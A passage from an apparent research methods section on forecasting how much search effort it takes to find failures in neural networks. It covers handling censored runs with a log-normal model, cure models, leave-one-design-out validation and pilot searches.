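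The analysis must include the censored runs. If the logarithm of effort is normal with mean m and standard deviation σ, a run that finds a failure contributes the probability density at the effort it took. A run that stops at limit c without a failure contributes the probability that its effort would have exceeded the limit,

1 − Φ((log c − m) / σ).

For example, suppose σ is 1 in natural logarithms and a run reaches 10,000 queries without a failure. The probability of this is 1.1% if the true median is 1,000 queries and 24% if it is 5,000, so the censored run is evidence for the higher median. Some seeds may have no failure within the budget at all, and a normal curve can't represent infinite effort. Medical statisticians use a cure model for patients who will never relapse, which adds a separate probability that the event never happens. On small networks, a verifier could check some of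 these seeds directly.

The researchers would then fit the network term to depth, width and the other structural measures, and forecast effort on networks left out of the fit. When they leave out a design, they should leave out every copy with that depth and width, since otherwise the model could reproduce the result for a near-identical network. Leaving out each of the 16 designs in turn would give 16 forecasts for each recipe and method, and a rank correlation of about 0.5 would be significant at the 5% level. Leaving out all the largest designs together would be a harder but more useful test, since a team would most want a forecast before training a network larger than any it has tried.

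The forecast should also be compared with pilot searches. If effort on one network varies between seeds with a standard deviation of two doublings, the average from k complete pilot searches has an error of about 2/√k doublings. Four searches estimate typical effort to within a factor of 2, and 16 to within a factor of 1.4. A structural forecast that is usually wrong by a factor of 2 would therefore save the tester only about four searches. That could still be worthwhile if each search takes days or the network doesn't exist yet.

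The pilot should use seeds from the main experiment, because their average difficulty is already known and the tester can correct for a pilot that happens to use hard ones. If search effort were as strongly correlated across networks as the critical radii of Bosman and colleagues' training images, this correction would remove about 55% of the variation between seeds, and the pilot would need fewer than half as many searches for the same accuracy. With the weaker correlation from the test images, it would need about 61% as many.
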